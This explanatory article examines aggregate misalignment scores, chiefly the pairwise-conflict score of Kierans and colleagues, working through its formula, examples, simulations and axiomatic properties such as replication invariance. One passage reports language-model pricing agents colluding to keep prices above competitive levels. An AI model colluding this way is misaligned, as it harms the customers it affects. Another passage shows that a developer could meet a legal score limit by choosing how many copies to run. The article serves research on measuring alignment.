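# Axioms and impossibility results for aggregate misalignment scores

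## What an aggregate misalignment score measures

An aggregate misalignment score is a single number that summarizes how much the goals of many agents conflict. The agents may be people, AI systems or both, and they may conflict over many issues, some of which matter more than others. Such scores are part of the study of AI alignment, which *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) describes as the problem of ensuring that an AI system behaves well by the values of another entity, such as a person, an institution or humanity as a whole. Much of that research looks at one AI system and treats the people around it as if they agreed. Because people often disagree, *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents* (Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) proposed a score for whole populations, the pairwise-conflict score, which is the average weighted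 conflict between two randomly drawn agents, averaged over issues.

Economists and political theorists have long studied how to judge such a formula. Social choice theory studies how to combine individual inputs, such as votes, into a collective output. The theory of poverty measurement studies how to condense the hardships of millions of households into an index. Researchers in both fields judge a measure by writing down the properties it ought to have and proving which ones can hold together. Few of the proofs concern AI. Anyone applying one to misalignment first has to say what takes the place of the voter, the candidate or the poor household.

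### Agents, issues, conflict values and weights

An agent is a human or AI system that has goals and is included in the score. An issue is one area in which agents' goals can conflict, which Kierans and colleagues call a "problem area". Their example has two issues and three agents, who are a customer, a large retailer, and a recommender system (software that selects products to suggest) that mediates between them in the retailer's app. When the customer orders groceries, the suggestions save time. Late at night, the recommender steers the same customer toward clearance holiday items, which leads to guilt, wasted money and a refund to arrange.

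| Issue | Agent | Goal | Weight | Conflict with customer | Conflict with retailer | Conflict with recommender |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groceries | Customer | Convenience at a low price | 0.8 | – | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Groceries | Retailer | Increase net profits | 0.9 | 0.1 | – | 0.1 |
| Groceries | Recommender | Maximize checkout value | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | – |
| Household goods | Customer | Avoid impulse buying | 0.6 | – | 0.5 | 0.9 |
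| Household goods | Retailer | Move inventory | 0.7 | 0.5 | – | 0.3 |
| Household goods | Recommender | Maximize checkout value | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.3 | – |

A conflict value is a number from 0 (compatible) to 1 (mutually exclusive) for a pair of goals on one issue. Conflict is symmetric, so every value appears twice in the table. Kierans and colleagues define the value as the probability that two goals are incompatible, but they also use it for the degree of conflict. The 0.5 between customer and retailer could therefore mean a 50% chance of total conflict or a certainty of moderate conflict. The distinction matters for assessing worst cases, but an average comes out the same either way.

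A weight is a number from 0 to 1 for how much an agent cares about an issue. An agent's weights need not add up to 1, so an agent can care intensely about everything. Stakes are how much an agent stands to gain or lose on an issue. For voting, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* defines a voter's stake as the difference in utility between the outcome the voter prefers and the other one. Weights and stakes can differ, as the shopping example arguably shows. The recommender has a weight of 1.0 on household goods and the customer only 0.6, but the customer loses the money.

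The model allows each agent at most one goal per issue, and an agent with no goal on an issue conflicts with nobody over it. But a person may want to eat a cookie for pleasure and also want to avoid the sugar. Kierans and colleagues would split that issue into two, "consuming sugar" and "having the experience of eating a cookie". They hypothesize that such a split is always possible but have not tested this. They acknowledge that issues are hard to define precisely, and they leave open how to learn an agent's goals. The model also omits power relations between agents and any benefit that one agent's goal brings to another's.

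A situation is one complete state of affairs to be scored, including the agents and their goals, weights and conflicts. Changing a single entry in the table or adding a second customer creates a different situation.

### A population, a single system, or a ranking

People use "misalignment" for at least three quantities, and a score that suits one can mislead readers about the others.

The pairwise-conflict score measures conflict within a whole population. It counts conflict between customer and retailer the same way as conflict between customer and software, and it can be computed for a population with no AI.

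Developers usually want to know something narrower, which is how far one AI system departs from what the people it affects want from it. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1, a report on the model's testing, describes the model as a slight regression on "overall misaligned behavior" in an automated audit. This result summarizes one system's behavior more than its goals, and it does not measure whether the model's users agree with each other.

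Simple arithmetic shows how far the two quantities can diverge, though Kierans and colleagues do not work through these cases. If the retailer installs a new recommender that adopts the customer's goals on both issues, the gap between the AI and the customer drops to zero. Some conflict remains in the population because the retailer now disagrees with both of them. On household goods, the average conflict value over the three pairs, leaving weights aside, falls from 0.57 to 0.33. In the opposite and more worrying case, a thousand people agree perfectly and one AI system has goals that are mutually exclusive with theirs, with every weight at 1. The AI belongs to only 1,000 of the 500,500 possible pairs, so the average conflict between two randomly drawn agents is about 0.002, even though the AI opposes every person in the population.

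A ranking requires less than either of these. A regulator comparing five proposed deployments may need only their order from less to more misaligned. Sorting by any score produces such an order. The 2026 paper *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* uses the same construction for a related problem, in which a rule turns many individual rankings into a numerical reward and sorting the candidates by reward gives the collective ranking. The scores cannot be recovered from the ranking. Scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 put three situations in the same order as scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, and the order does not show that the third situation is far worse in the second case. The distinction matters because some theorems, including Arrow's impossibility theorem, restrict rankings and so apply to a score only through the order it produces.

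### Why people want one number

Critch and Krueger use "prepotent AI" to mean a technology whose deployment would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has, and which no group of humans could then stop or reverse. To separate "misaligned" prepotent AI from "not very well aligned" prepotent AI, they use human survival as the threshold, so a system is misaligned if its deployment would bring about conditions in which the human species cannot live. This test has two outcomes and needs no scale. They also note that a different threshold might make sense in contexts less focused on survival.

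Kierans and colleagues quote the question without the words that limit it to prepotent AI, so it also covers ordinary systems such as shopping software and self-driving cars. Whether humanity survives is not a useful threshold for these systems. Setting a threshold for them requires first defining a scale of misalignment.

They also suggest that policymakers could use misalignment scores to require new frontier models (the most capable ones) to reach certain alignment scores on some set of issues and preference data. The details of the formula would matter for such a legal minimum, because if the score changed whenever someone copied the agents or split one issue into two, a developer could pass the test without changing the model.

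The proposal is in some tension with its authors' claim that their model improves on "simple binary classifications or global numeric values". The tension is partly resolved because their score is always relative to a stated population and a stated set of issues, and they report a figure for each issue beside the overall one. But the overall figure is still one number, and a minimum requirement would probably apply to it.

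### Axioms, characterizations and impossibility results

In social choice theory, an axiom is a property that someone has defended on normative grounds and stated in exact mathematical terms. *What's in an axiom?* (Endriss and Schmidtlein, 2025) describes such a property as "obviously desirable", whereas an axiom in mathematical logic is obviously true. An axiom for a misalignment score must hold in every situation the score may be applied to. A score that has the required property in a thousand simulations still violates the axiom if it lacks that property in one admissible situation.

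This method produces two kinds of theorem. The first, a characterization, shows that exactly one rule, or one family of rules, satisfies a given set of axioms. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example is Kenneth May's 1952 theorem about votes between two options. May required a rule to accept every combination of votes, treat all voters alike, treat both options alike, and respond positively when voters switch sides, so that a single switch breaks a tie. Majority rule is the only rule that meets all four requirements.

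An impossibility result is a proof that no score satisfies every axiom in a given set. Alkire and Foster proved one in *Dimensional and Distributional Contributions to Multidimensional Poverty* (2016) for indices that combine several kinds of deprivation, such as poor health and lack of schooling. Policymakers like to split such an index into the contribution of each kind. They may also want the index to fall whenever inequality among the poor falls in a certain way. Each property is reasonable, but Alkire and Foster showed that in effect no index can have both.

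A theorem of this kind forces a choice between properties but doesn't determine which to keep. Alkire and Foster kept the split by kind of deprivation, because governments use it to allocate budgets, and recommended tracking inequality among the poor with additional measures. A reader who cares more about inequality could accept their proof and make the opposite choice. May's axioms can also be rejected. For example, a jury that presumes innocence deliberately treats its two possible verdicts unequally, and few people object. Endriss and Schmidtlein say explicitly that mathematics cannot settle which properties are reasonable to demand; that requires ethical argument or common sense. Theorists disagree about how much an impossibility result should change our views. Endriss and Schmidtlein cite Charles Plott, who held that such theorems oblige us to alter our philosophical positions, and Philippe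 Mongin, who warned against reading too much into technical results.

AI researchers have begun to use the method, mostly for training. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) starts from the finding that standard ways of training a model on people's comparisons amount to a voting rule, the Borda count, in which each option earns points according to its place on each ballot. Developers often adopted this rule unintentionally. The proposed remedy, "axiomatic alignment", is to state the desired properties first and then design the training to satisfy them. Although a misalignment score measures conflict among preferences rather than combining them, its formula also satisfies some axioms and violates others, whether or not its designers had any in mind.

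### The properties in plain terms

Most of the properties below come from voting theory and poverty measurement and are adapted here to misalignment. The adaptation needs care in one place, because a single person can be poor, but misalignment in this model requires conflict between two members of a population.

- *Anonymity*: the score does not change when agents swap names. If the retailer and the recommender exchanged all their goals and weights, the score would stay the same.
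- *Replication invariance*: the score does not change when every agent is copied the same number of times. Two identical customers, two identical retailers and two identical recommenders would score the same as one of each.
- *Monotonicity*: a change that counts as more conflict never lowers the score. Raising the conflict value between customer and recommender on household goods from 0.9 to 1 must not bring the score down.
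- *Sensitivity to stakes*: the score rises when an agent comes to stand to lose more on an issue where it is in conflict. The score should be higher if the impulse purchase costs the customer a month's rent than if it costs ten dollars.
- *Subgroup decomposability*: the overall score is the size-weighted sum of the scores of the population's subgroups. If 30 agents in one region score 0.2 and 10 agents in another score 0.6, all 40 together must score 0.3.
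- *Issue breakdown*: the overall score is a weighted sum of parts, each depending on one issue only. The part for groceries would stay put however bitter the dispute over household goods became.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: how two situations compare depends only on how each input compares those two. New information about a third shop must not reverse the order of the first two.

Several of these have stronger and weaker versions. In *The framework*, a book chapter on the properties of poverty measures, strong monotonicity requires the index to move in the right direction, while weak monotonicity also allows it to stay unchanged. Subgroup consistency is a weaker version of subgroup decomposability. It requires the national figure to fall if poverty falls in one of two regions and stays constant in the other, with no change in population. An index can meet that condition without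 being a weighted sum. Issue breakdown is stricter than Alkire and Foster's "dimensional breakdown", which applies only after the analyst has decided who counts as poor and allows every part of the breakdown to use that information. The pairwise model has no corresponding step.

Applying independence of irrelevant alternatives also requires deciding what counts as an "input". In an election, the inputs are the voters' rankings of the candidates. For misalignment, situations replace candidates, and the inputs could be one ranking per agent, by how much conflict that agent faces, or one ranking per issue, by the conflict on that issue alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that Arrow's framework covers rankings by several criteria as well as rankings by several people, so the mathematics permits either reading. Suppose there is one ranking per issue, and shop A has more conflict than shop B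 over groceries but less over household goods. The axiom doesn't determine which of the two shops is worse overall, but it requires that the verdict stay the same if only shop C's position in the two rankings changes.

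## The pairwise-conflict score, step by step

The pairwise-conflict score adapts an older formula for measuring public controversy. Several of its features come from that formula, including the use of random pairs and the treatment of agents with no goal.

### The contention model

Climate change causes little disagreement among scientists but a great deal among the American public. *Modeling Controversy within Populations* (Jang, Dori-Hacohen and Allan, 2017) therefore proposes measuring controversy relative to a particular population. It defines the "contention" of a topic as the probability that two people drawn at random from the population hold conflicting stances on it, where a person with no stance conflicts with nobody.

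The UK's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union illustrates the calculation. Leave won 51.9% of the vote, so the chance that two randomly drawn voters are one Leave voter and one Remain voter is 2 × 0.519 × 0.481, or just under 0.5. The maximum for two camps is 0.5. Jang and colleagues divide by this maximum so that the most divided population always scores 1. The referendum scores 1.00, while Gibraltar, where 95.9% voted Remain, scores 0.16.

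"The Dress", a photograph whose colors divided internet users in 2015, scored 0.88, so contention alone could not separate it from the referendum. Jang and colleagues therefore multiplied contention by importance, the share of the population that a topic affects. They tested the product by ranking Wikipedia articles and comparing the ranking with existing lists of controversial articles. Contention alone ranked a controversial article above an uncontroversial one about 64.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Multiplying by importance raised the figure to 66.0%. The gain is small, but the test compared the formula with independent judgments.

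Kierans and colleagues presented a first adaptation to AI at a workshop in 2022. A 2023 workshop version replaced stances with goals and topics with issues, and let the population include AI systems, but otherwise kept the contention formula almost unchanged. The full version, published in the proceedings of the AAAI artificial intelligence conference in April 2025, added weights and an average over issues, and required the two agents in a pair to be different.

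The 2025 paper extends the contention model by giving each agent its own weight on each issue. It somewhat overstates the change by listing varying levels of conflict and importance among its extensions. An early preprint, *Is Climate Change Controversial?* (Dori-Hacohen, Jang and Allan, 2017), treated conflict between stances as a yes-or-no matter, but the general formula of Jang and colleagues already gave each pair of stances a probability of conflict. They also measured importance, though with only one figure per topic for the whole population.

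### Building the formula

The calculation starts with one issue and two different agents, with every agent equally likely to be drawn. An analyst could make some agents more likely to be drawn, or scale up part of the population. Kierans and colleagues advise against this because they think the model's practical value lies in aligning AI more fairly.

The next step is to look up the conflict value for the two agents' goals, which can represent mild friction as well as total opposition. Each issue has its own conflict values, so two agents can be allies on one issue and opponents on another. Kierans and colleagues call this the "strange bedfellows" effect.

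The conflict value is then multiplied by the geometric mean of the two agents' weights, which is the square root of their product. For weights of 0.25 and 1 the geometric mean is 0.5, while the ordinary average is 0.625. Kierans and colleagues give four reasons for this choice:

- It captures a middle ground between the two weights.
- It reduces the effect of a conflict when one agent cares a lot and the other cares little.
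- It is less sensitive to extreme values than the ordinary average.
- It stays on the same scale as the original weights.

These four reasons narrow the choice, but they also apply to the harmonic mean, which is twice the product of the weights divided by their sum. The two means nearly agree when the weights are similar. For weights of 0.01 and 1, however, the geometric mean is 0.1 and the harmonic mean is about 0.02, so the same dispute would count about five times as much under the geometric mean. The third reason also holds only for extremely high weights, because a weight close to zero pulls the geometric mean down much further than it pulls the ordinary average.

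Averaging these products over all pairs gives the score for the issue. With n agents, where c(a, b) is the conflict value for agents a and b, and w(a) and w(b) are their weights:

issue score = [1 / (n × (n − 1))] × Σ c(a, b) × √(w(a) × w(b))

The sum covers every ordered pair of different agents, so it counts each pair twice, as does the divisor n × (n − 1). Kierans and colleagues write the result as a probability, but with weights it is easier to read as the average weighted conflict in a random pair.

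The last step averages over the m issues:

overall score = (1 / m) × Σ issue scores

Kierans and colleagues chose the ordinary average here so that issues differ in importance only through the agents' weights. They also wanted an increase on one issue to cancel an equal decrease on another. As a side effect, issues with no conflict count as much as any others, so adding them to the list lowers the overall score.

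They considered making each agent's weights add up to 1 but rejected the idea as unintuitive, because the scores then depended more on the number of issues than on the agents' priorities. For example, an agent that spreads its weight evenly over ten issues has a weight of only 0.1 on each. If all agents do this, the score is a tenth of what it would be with full weights, even if they disagree about everything.

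### The shopping example in full

The customer, the retailer and the recommender form three pairs, so each issue requires three products.

| Issue | Pair | Conflict value | Geometric mean of weights | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groceries | Customer and retailer | 0.1 | √(0.8 × 0.9) = 0.849 | 0.085 |
| Groceries | Customer and recommender | 0.1 | √(0.8 × 1.0) = 0.894 | 0.089 |
| Groceries | Retailer and recommender | 0.1 | √(0.9 × 1.0) = 0.949 | 0.095 |
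| Household goods | Customer and retailer | 0.5 | √(0.6 × 0.7) = 0.648 | 0.324 |
| Household goods | Customer and recommender | 0.9 | √(0.6 × 1.0) = 0.775 | 0.697 |
| Household goods | Retailer and recommender | 0.3 | √(0.7 × 1.0) = 0.837 | 0.251 |

The three grocery products average 0.09 and the three household products average 0.42. Before rounding, the two issue scores average 0.257, which Kierans and colleagues report as 0.26.

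The issue scores contain information that the overall score omits. An overall score of 0.26 could describe two mildly contentious issues, but this population has one issue with almost no conflict and one with a serious dispute. Breaking the scores down by pair adds more detail, showing that the customer and the recommender account for more than half of the conflict over household goods.

Kierans and colleagues observe that the results fit the intuition that the three agents are much better aligned on groceries. This only weakly supports the formula, because the illustrative inputs already reflect that intuition. The conflict values are 0.1 for groceries and 0.3 to 0.9 for the other issue, so almost any average would put the issues in this order.

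The example also shows that the rule for drawing pairs can affect the score. Jang and colleagues drew with replacement, so the same person could come up twice, and noted that this choice makes little difference except in extremely small populations. With only three agents, drawing with replacement would pair an agent with itself in a third of all draws, at zero conflict, and the overall score would be 0.17 instead of 0.26.

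### Mutually exclusive goals and the ceiling

The formula becomes simpler if all goals on an issue exclude one another, every agent has a goal and every weight is 1. Each pair then contributes either 0 or 1, and the score is the chance that two random agents have different goals. Economists call this a fractionalization index and use it to measure, for example, how linguistically divided a country is. In a large population, the score equals 1 minus the sum of the squared group shares. Groups of 50%, 30% and 20% give 1 − (0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04), or 0.62.

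Kierans and colleagues do not make this connection, but it follows from their formula by simple algebra. We can therefore use existing theory about fractionalization to judge the score, including the objection that such an index can miss polarization between a few large camps.

Agents without a goal lower the score. Suppose 40% of a large population has no goal on an issue and the rest splits evenly between two exclusive goals. The chance of drawing a conflicting pair is 2 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.18. If everyone held one of the two goals, still split evenly, the chance would be 0.5.

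The score is highest when the agents divide equally among the available goals. With k equally held goals, it approaches (k − 1)/k from above as the population grows, so the limit is 0.5 for two goals, 0.75 for four and 0.9 for ten. Kierans and colleagues call (k − 1)/k an "exclusive upper bound", but their formula for a finite population of n agents gives a maximum of n(k − 1)/(k(n − 1)), which is always higher. With two mutually exclusive goals, the maximum is 1 for two agents, 0.67 for four, 0.56 for ten and 0.5005 for a thousand.

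Jang and colleagues divided the score by its ceiling so that it could reach 1, but Kierans and colleagues left the ceiling in place. In the 2023 workshop version, they called a score that stays below 1 "a feature rather than a bug" because a population with incompatible goals is impossible to align fully. This explains why such a population should not score 0, but not why it should be unable to score 1. A better argument for keeping the ceiling is that, after division, a population split evenly between two exclusive goals and one split evenly among ten would both score 1, instead of 0.5 and 0.9. Someone who thinks that two hostile camps are at least as bad as ten small ones might welcome that change.

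### The simulations

Kierans and colleagues ran five simulation experiments to see how the score changes with its inputs. Their program creates an artificial world with a chosen number of issues, goals and agents, where every agent has a goal on every issue. It sets the goals, weights and conflict values either at random or to preset values, then computes the score.

The first two experiments assigned goals at random, with all goals mutually exclusive and all weights at 1, and ran each setting 100 times. One used three goals per issue and varied the number of issues. Scores varied widely when there were few agents and converged as the population grew, to a level that did not depend on the number of issues. The other used four issues and varied the number of goals per issue, k. Scores rose with k and approached (k − 1)/k in large populations. Probability theory predicts both results, because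 any two agents with random goals differ on a given issue with probability (k − 1)/k. The expected score is therefore the same at every population size, and only the spread around it shrinks as the population grows.

Another experiment used 1,000 agents and one issue, and varied the share of agents holding the first goal while dividing the remaining agents evenly among the other goals. The score peaked when all goals had equal support and fell as one goal came to dominate. For two goals, the formula gives about 0.5 for an even split and 0.18 for a 90%-10% split.

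Kierans and colleagues lowered the weight of one group of agents on one issue and left every other weight at 1. They report that a weight of zero effectively eliminates misalignment on that issue. This is true when there are two goals, because every conflict then involves the group with zero weight. With four equally held goals, the other three groups still conflict with each other, and misalignment on the issue falls from 0.75 to about 0.375 under the formula. The effect on the overall score shrinks as the number of issues grows, because each issue then makes up a smaller part of the average.

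The final experiment gave 120 agents random weights between 0.25 and 0.75 and assigned each issue a single conflict value for all its pairs of goals. Worlds with the same average conflict had similar scores, however that conflict was spread over the issues. A world with total conflict on one issue and none on another therefore scored about the same as a world with moderate conflict on both. Kierans and colleagues regard this as evidence that the model gives a holistic view of misalignment. It is a drawback for anyone concerned with worst cases, because low conflict on other issues can offset total conflict on a critical one.

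The simulations confirm that the score behaves as its formula implies, but they cannot show that it measures misalignment well, because nothing in them is independent of the formula. Testing that would require comparing scores with external evidence, such as people's judgments of which populations are more misaligned or records of how often agents fail to cooperate. The Wikipedia test of the contention model was a modest attempt at such a comparison.

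### Assumptions and recent criticism

The score assumes that conflict is symmetric and that each agent has at most one goal per issue. It leaves out power relations and synergies, so two agents that help each other count the same as two that just don't conflict.

Kierans and colleagues also discuss an exception to the rule that an agent without a goal conflicts with nobody. An agent that wants to persuade others to adopt new goals may conflict with people who have no position. Kierans and colleagues suggest assigning conflict values to such pairs, or adding goals about which goals to have, such as "Mind my own business".

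The model describes a single moment. Repeating the measurement produces a series over time, but the model does not explain why the agents' goals change. In *The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment*, Carichon, Khandelwal and colleagues (2025) argue that this change is central to the problem, because AI agents that work together learn from each other and adapt. They call for new metrics for interacting agents. They do not discuss the pairwise-conflict score, but two of the dangers they describe would be hard to detect with it.

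One danger is groupthink, in which group members adopt a dominant member's values even when the result is bad for most of them. As their goals converge, the pairwise-conflict score falls toward zero. The other danger is collusion. Carichon and colleagues cite evidence that pricing agents built on language models can jointly keep prices above competitive levels. Suppose there are three sellers and one customer, with all weights at 1. While the sellers compete, each pair of sellers has a conflict value of 1, and each seller has a conflict value of 0.2 with the customer. The score is (3 × 1 + 3 × 0.2)/6, or 0.6. If the sellers collude, the conflict among them drops to 0 and each one's conflict with the customer rises to 1. The score falls to 0.5 although the customer is worse off.

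A defender of the score could reply that the population does contain less conflict after the sellers collude, and that an analyst who cares about the customer should look at the pairs that include the customer. This answer is reasonable for research but less satisfactory for a regulator who sees only the overall figure.

LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, argues that misalignment between AI systems and their human principals (economists' term for people who delegate a task to another party) has three sources: badly specified objectives, unequal information, and disagreement among the principals themselves. Reducing one does not guarantee a reduction in the others. The pairwise-conflict score is well suited to measuring disagreement among principals, and it can capture a badly specified objective if the analyst knows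 the system's actual goal. It does not capture unequal information, because a system whose goals match its users' would add no conflict with them to the score, even if nobody could check what the system was doing.

There is also some evidence that combining several factors into one number can make predictions worse. *The Axiom of Consent* (Farzulla, 2026) proposes a "friction" index that multiplies stakes by an information term and divides by an alignment term. In exploratory simulations of AI agents sharing resources, the index predicted gaps in reward less well than a model that estimated the effects separately. This shows why a plausible way of combining factors needs testing against outcomes. It does not refute the pairwise-conflict score, because that score uses a different formula and Farzulla describes the simulated measures as narrow stand-ins for alignment and information.

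### Which axioms the score satisfies

Kierans and colleagues justify their formula by intuition and simulation. They do not derive it from a set of required properties, so they do not show whether another formula would serve better. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) applies axioms to a related problem. It proposes using axioms from social choice theory to check how AI systems respond to people's preferences, and measuring how far a system satisfies each one. It also questions whether anonymity is appropriate when a system affects some people much more than others. The same doubt applies to a misalignment score, so satisfying an axiom does not always make a score better.

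The verdicts below follow from the formula by short calculations that Kierans and colleagues do not present. The table uses the simplest version of monotonicity, in which one conflict value rises and everything else stays fixed.

| Axiom | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymity | Passes | The formula treats all agents alike, so swapping their names changes nothing. |
| Replication invariance | Fails | Two agents with exclusive goals and full weights score 1, but two copies of each score 0.67. |
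| Monotonicity | Passes | A higher conflict value raises the score, or leaves it unchanged if either agent's weight is 0. |
| Sensitivity to stakes | Fails | Stakes affect the score only if the agents' weights happen to reflect them. |
| Subgroup decomposability | Fails | Two equal groups can each score 0 internally and about 0.5 together. |
| Issue breakdown | Passes | The overall score is an average of issue scores, each based on one issue only. |
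| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Depends on the inputs | A third situation never affects the comparison of two, but the comparison uses amounts of conflict, which rankings alone do not supply. |

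## Treating agents alike, and what happens when agents are copied

Anonymity requires a score to stay the same when agents swap names. Bossert, D'Ambrosio and La Ferrara (2011), in *A Generalized Index of Fractionalization*, call the axiom "very uncontroversial" for measures of social diversity, since it requires only that individuals be treated impartially. Anonymity also helps in comparing populations of different sizes, as Subramanian (2010) explains in *Variable Populations and Inequality-Sensitive Ethical Judgments*. A town of three people and a town of four may have no residents in common, but an anonymous index can treat the larger town as the smaller one plus a newcomer. A regulator comparing two deployments with different users relies on the same step.

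Under anonymity, each copy of a software agent on the list of agents has as much influence on the misalignment score as any human. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, note that anyone with enough hardware can copy software quickly and exactly, so digital minds could outnumber humans within a fraction of a human lifetime. They take seriously the principle that two beings with the same functionality and conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever their material or origin. But they expect that if humans could duplicate themselves, constitutions would change to stop elections from going to whoever could afford the most "voting-clones". They also leave open whether an exact copy is a new person or another instance of the old one, which anyone computing a misalignment score has to settle before listing the agents.

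### Copying every agent

The mildest case is copying every agent the same number of times. Replication invariance requires the score to stay the same in this case, but the pairwise-conflict score changes. One human and one AI with mutually exclusive goals and weights of 1 have a score of 1. With two of each, only four of the six pairs are in conflict, so the score is 0.67, and for large equal camps it approaches 0.5. The score drops because the formula pairs each agent with its copies, with which it has zero conflict, but never pairs an agent with itself.

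Turning each of n agents into m identical ones multiplies the score by m(n − 1)/(mn − 1). Kierans and colleagues remark that it is easy to add more agents of each kind to their shopping example and recalculate. Adding a second customer, retailer and recommender lowers the score from 0.26 to 0.21, although no agent's goals have changed. The score also falls in their other case study, in which an autonomous vehicle and a pedestrian may conflict over eight issues, such as collisions and red lights. If they conflict totally on all eight, the formula gives 0.21 for one vehicle and one pedestrian, but 0.11 for 500 of each. The effect is negligible when the population is already large, and doubling a thousand agents lowers the score by 0.05%.

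Drawing the two agents with replacement, as the older contention model does, repairs the failure:

issue score = (1 / n²) × Σ c(a, b) × √(w(a) × w(b))

Including each agent paired with itself, at zero conflict, multiplies the published score by (n − 1)/n, where n is the number of agents. One human against one AI then scores 0.5, as do two against two and a thousand against a thousand. With k equal camps in total conflict, the score is (k − 1)/k at every population size.

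A theorem supports this repair. Bossert and colleagues consider measures of diversity computed from the similarity of every pair of individuals, and impose four axioms:

- *Normalization*: a population of identical individuals scores 0, and one of completely dissimilar individuals scores more than 0.
- *Anonymity*: swapping individuals changes nothing.
- *Additivity*: roughly, each pair's similarity contributes separately to the total.
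- *Replication invariance*: copying a population of completely dissimilar individuals leaves its score unchanged.

Bossert and colleagues prove that the only measures satisfying all four axioms are the average dissimilarity between two individuals drawn with replacement and positive multiples of that average. Applying the theorem to misalignment requires treating weighted conflict as dissimilarity. Their main statement assumes that two fully similar individuals have the same similarity to everyone else. Misalignment violates this assumption, since an agent with no goal is compatible with both sides of a dispute, but they report that the theorem holds without it. The published score satisfies only the first three axioms, so anyone who also accepts the fourth has to switch to the repaired formula.

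There are reasons to hesitate over the fourth property, replication invariance. Subramanian proved that no ranking of societies by income inequality can satisfy it together with two other plausible properties. The first is that when one person owns everything in a society, adding a second, equally rich person lowers inequality. The second is that adding a penniless person to the original society does not raise inequality, because it was already at its maximum.

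A similar impossibility holds for misalignment, although Subramanian does not discuss it. No score can satisfy replication invariance, give the same value to every population in which all pairs are in total conflict (on the grounds that such conflict cannot get worse), and rise whenever conflict values rise between agents with full weights. Suppose one human and one AI are in total conflict, and both are copied. By replication invariance, the score stays the same. Now suppose each copy comes into total conflict with its original. Conflict has risen, so the score must rise. But all pairs are again in total conflict, so the score must also equal that of the original two agents.

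Each formula so far violates a different requirement. The published score violates replication invariance. The repaired score does not give total conflict a common value, since two mutual enemies score 0.5 and ten score 0.9. The contention measure of Dori-Hacohen and colleagues, which divides by the ceiling for the number of stances, satisfies both requirements but sometimes falls when conflict rises. A hundred people split evenly between two stances score 1. If one of them adopts a third stance that conflicts with both, the ceiling rises from 1/2 to 2/3 and the score falls to 0.76.

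Bossert and colleagues would give up the common value because they find it plausible that a population with more groups of one is more diverse. Giving it up seems best for comparing populations of different sizes, but it is awkward for very small ones, where a user and an assistant with mutually exclusive goals would score only 0.5.

### Copying one side

Replication invariance does not stop the score from changing when someone copies only some of the agents. One human against one AI scores 1 under the published formula. One human against 99 copies of that AI scores 0.02, because only 99 of the 4,950 pairs include the human. The repaired formula also gives 0.02. The human faces at least as much opposition as before, but almost all of the agents now agree with each other.

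Copying can also push the score up. A thousand like-minded humans and one hostile AI score about 0.002. With a thousand copies of the AI, the score rises to 0.5, and with a hundred thousand it falls to 0.02. A developer legally required to keep the score below some maximum could therefore comply by running either very few copies or very many.

The low score for a single hostile AI is a problem in itself. Any one agent belongs to a fraction 2/n of the pairs, which for one AI among 1,000 humans is 0.2%. Suppose the humans conflict with each other at an average of 0.3. The score is then 0.299 if the AI is compatible with all of them and 0.301 if it is in total conflict with all of them. A small error in measuring what the humans want would hide the difference. Few people would object if a single human at odds with everybody changed the score just as little. The AI is more troubling because it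 may deal with all thousand people, and the formula has no term for how many people an agent deals with.

These results are hard to avoid while treating agents alike. A score computed only from goals, weights and conflict values has to treat 99 copies of an AI the same way as 99 people who happen to agree. Suppose that copying an agent must never change the score. If 999 people are on one side of a dispute and one is on the other, we can remove duplicates one at a time, without changing the score, until one person remains on each side. A 500–500 split reduces to the same two people in the same way, so both populations must have the same score. A remedy for copying therefore has to ignore how many agents hold each view or take account of who the agents are.

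### Duplicated options and duplicated voters

Voting theory has a well-known axiom about copies, but it concerns candidates. In *Independence of Clones as a Criterion for Voting Rules*, Tideman (1987) calls a set of candidates clones if no voter ranks an outsider between them or level with any of them. Independence of clones requires that removing one clone from the ballot neither changes whether some member of the set wins nor affects any outsider's chances. Plurality voting fails because clones split their vote. Tideman recalls running for class treasurer against one girl, nominating her best friend as well, and winning with 13 votes to their 12 and 11. The Borda count can fail in the opposite direction, since a candidate gains points from having a clone ranked just below.

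In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) apply the idea to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's choices between pairs of answers. Those people are the voters, and nearly identical answers are the clones. Procaccia et al. prove that adding clones can significantly change what the standard algorithm learns. Their alternative gives less weight to answers that resemble others. Near-duplicates affected it much less in a test on responses to a single prompt, with language models in place of human judges.

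In both works, the options multiply while the voters stay the same. In a misalignment score, the agents correspond to the voters and their goals to the options. The pairwise-conflict score passes this version of the clone test, in which goals are duplicated. If half the copies of an AI switch to a reworded goal that is compatible with the old one and conflicts just as much with everything else, the score does not change. But it can still drop from 1 to 0.02 when the agents are copied.

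For voters, Tideman defines a different property, homogeneity, under which repeating the entire electorate any number of times leaves the winners unchanged. This is the counterpart of replication invariance, and it does not cover copying only some voters. *False-name-proofness* covers that case by requiring that no voter benefit from casting duplicate votes. According to *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation* (2025), results are mostly negative when voters may have any preferences. If the rule must also withstand one voter casting several different votes, only constant rules qualify, which choose the same option whatever the voters want. The theorems assume voters who care about the outcome, so they do not transfer directly to a score, but a developer who chooses how many copies to run to reach a target score would be in a similar position.

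### Possible remedies

The table applies five methods to three populations. In each population, all humans agree with one another and are in total conflict with the AIs. The calculations follow from the definitions and do not appear in Kierans and colleagues' paper.

| Method | 1 human, 1 AI | 1 human, 99 copies | 1,000 humans, 1 AI | Property given up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published formula | 1 | 0.02 | 0.002 | Replication invariance |
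| Drawing with replacement | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.002 | Same value for all cases of total conflict |
| Counting distinct goals | 1 | 1 | 1 | Monotonicity |
| Half the draws for humans, half for AIs | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Anonymity |
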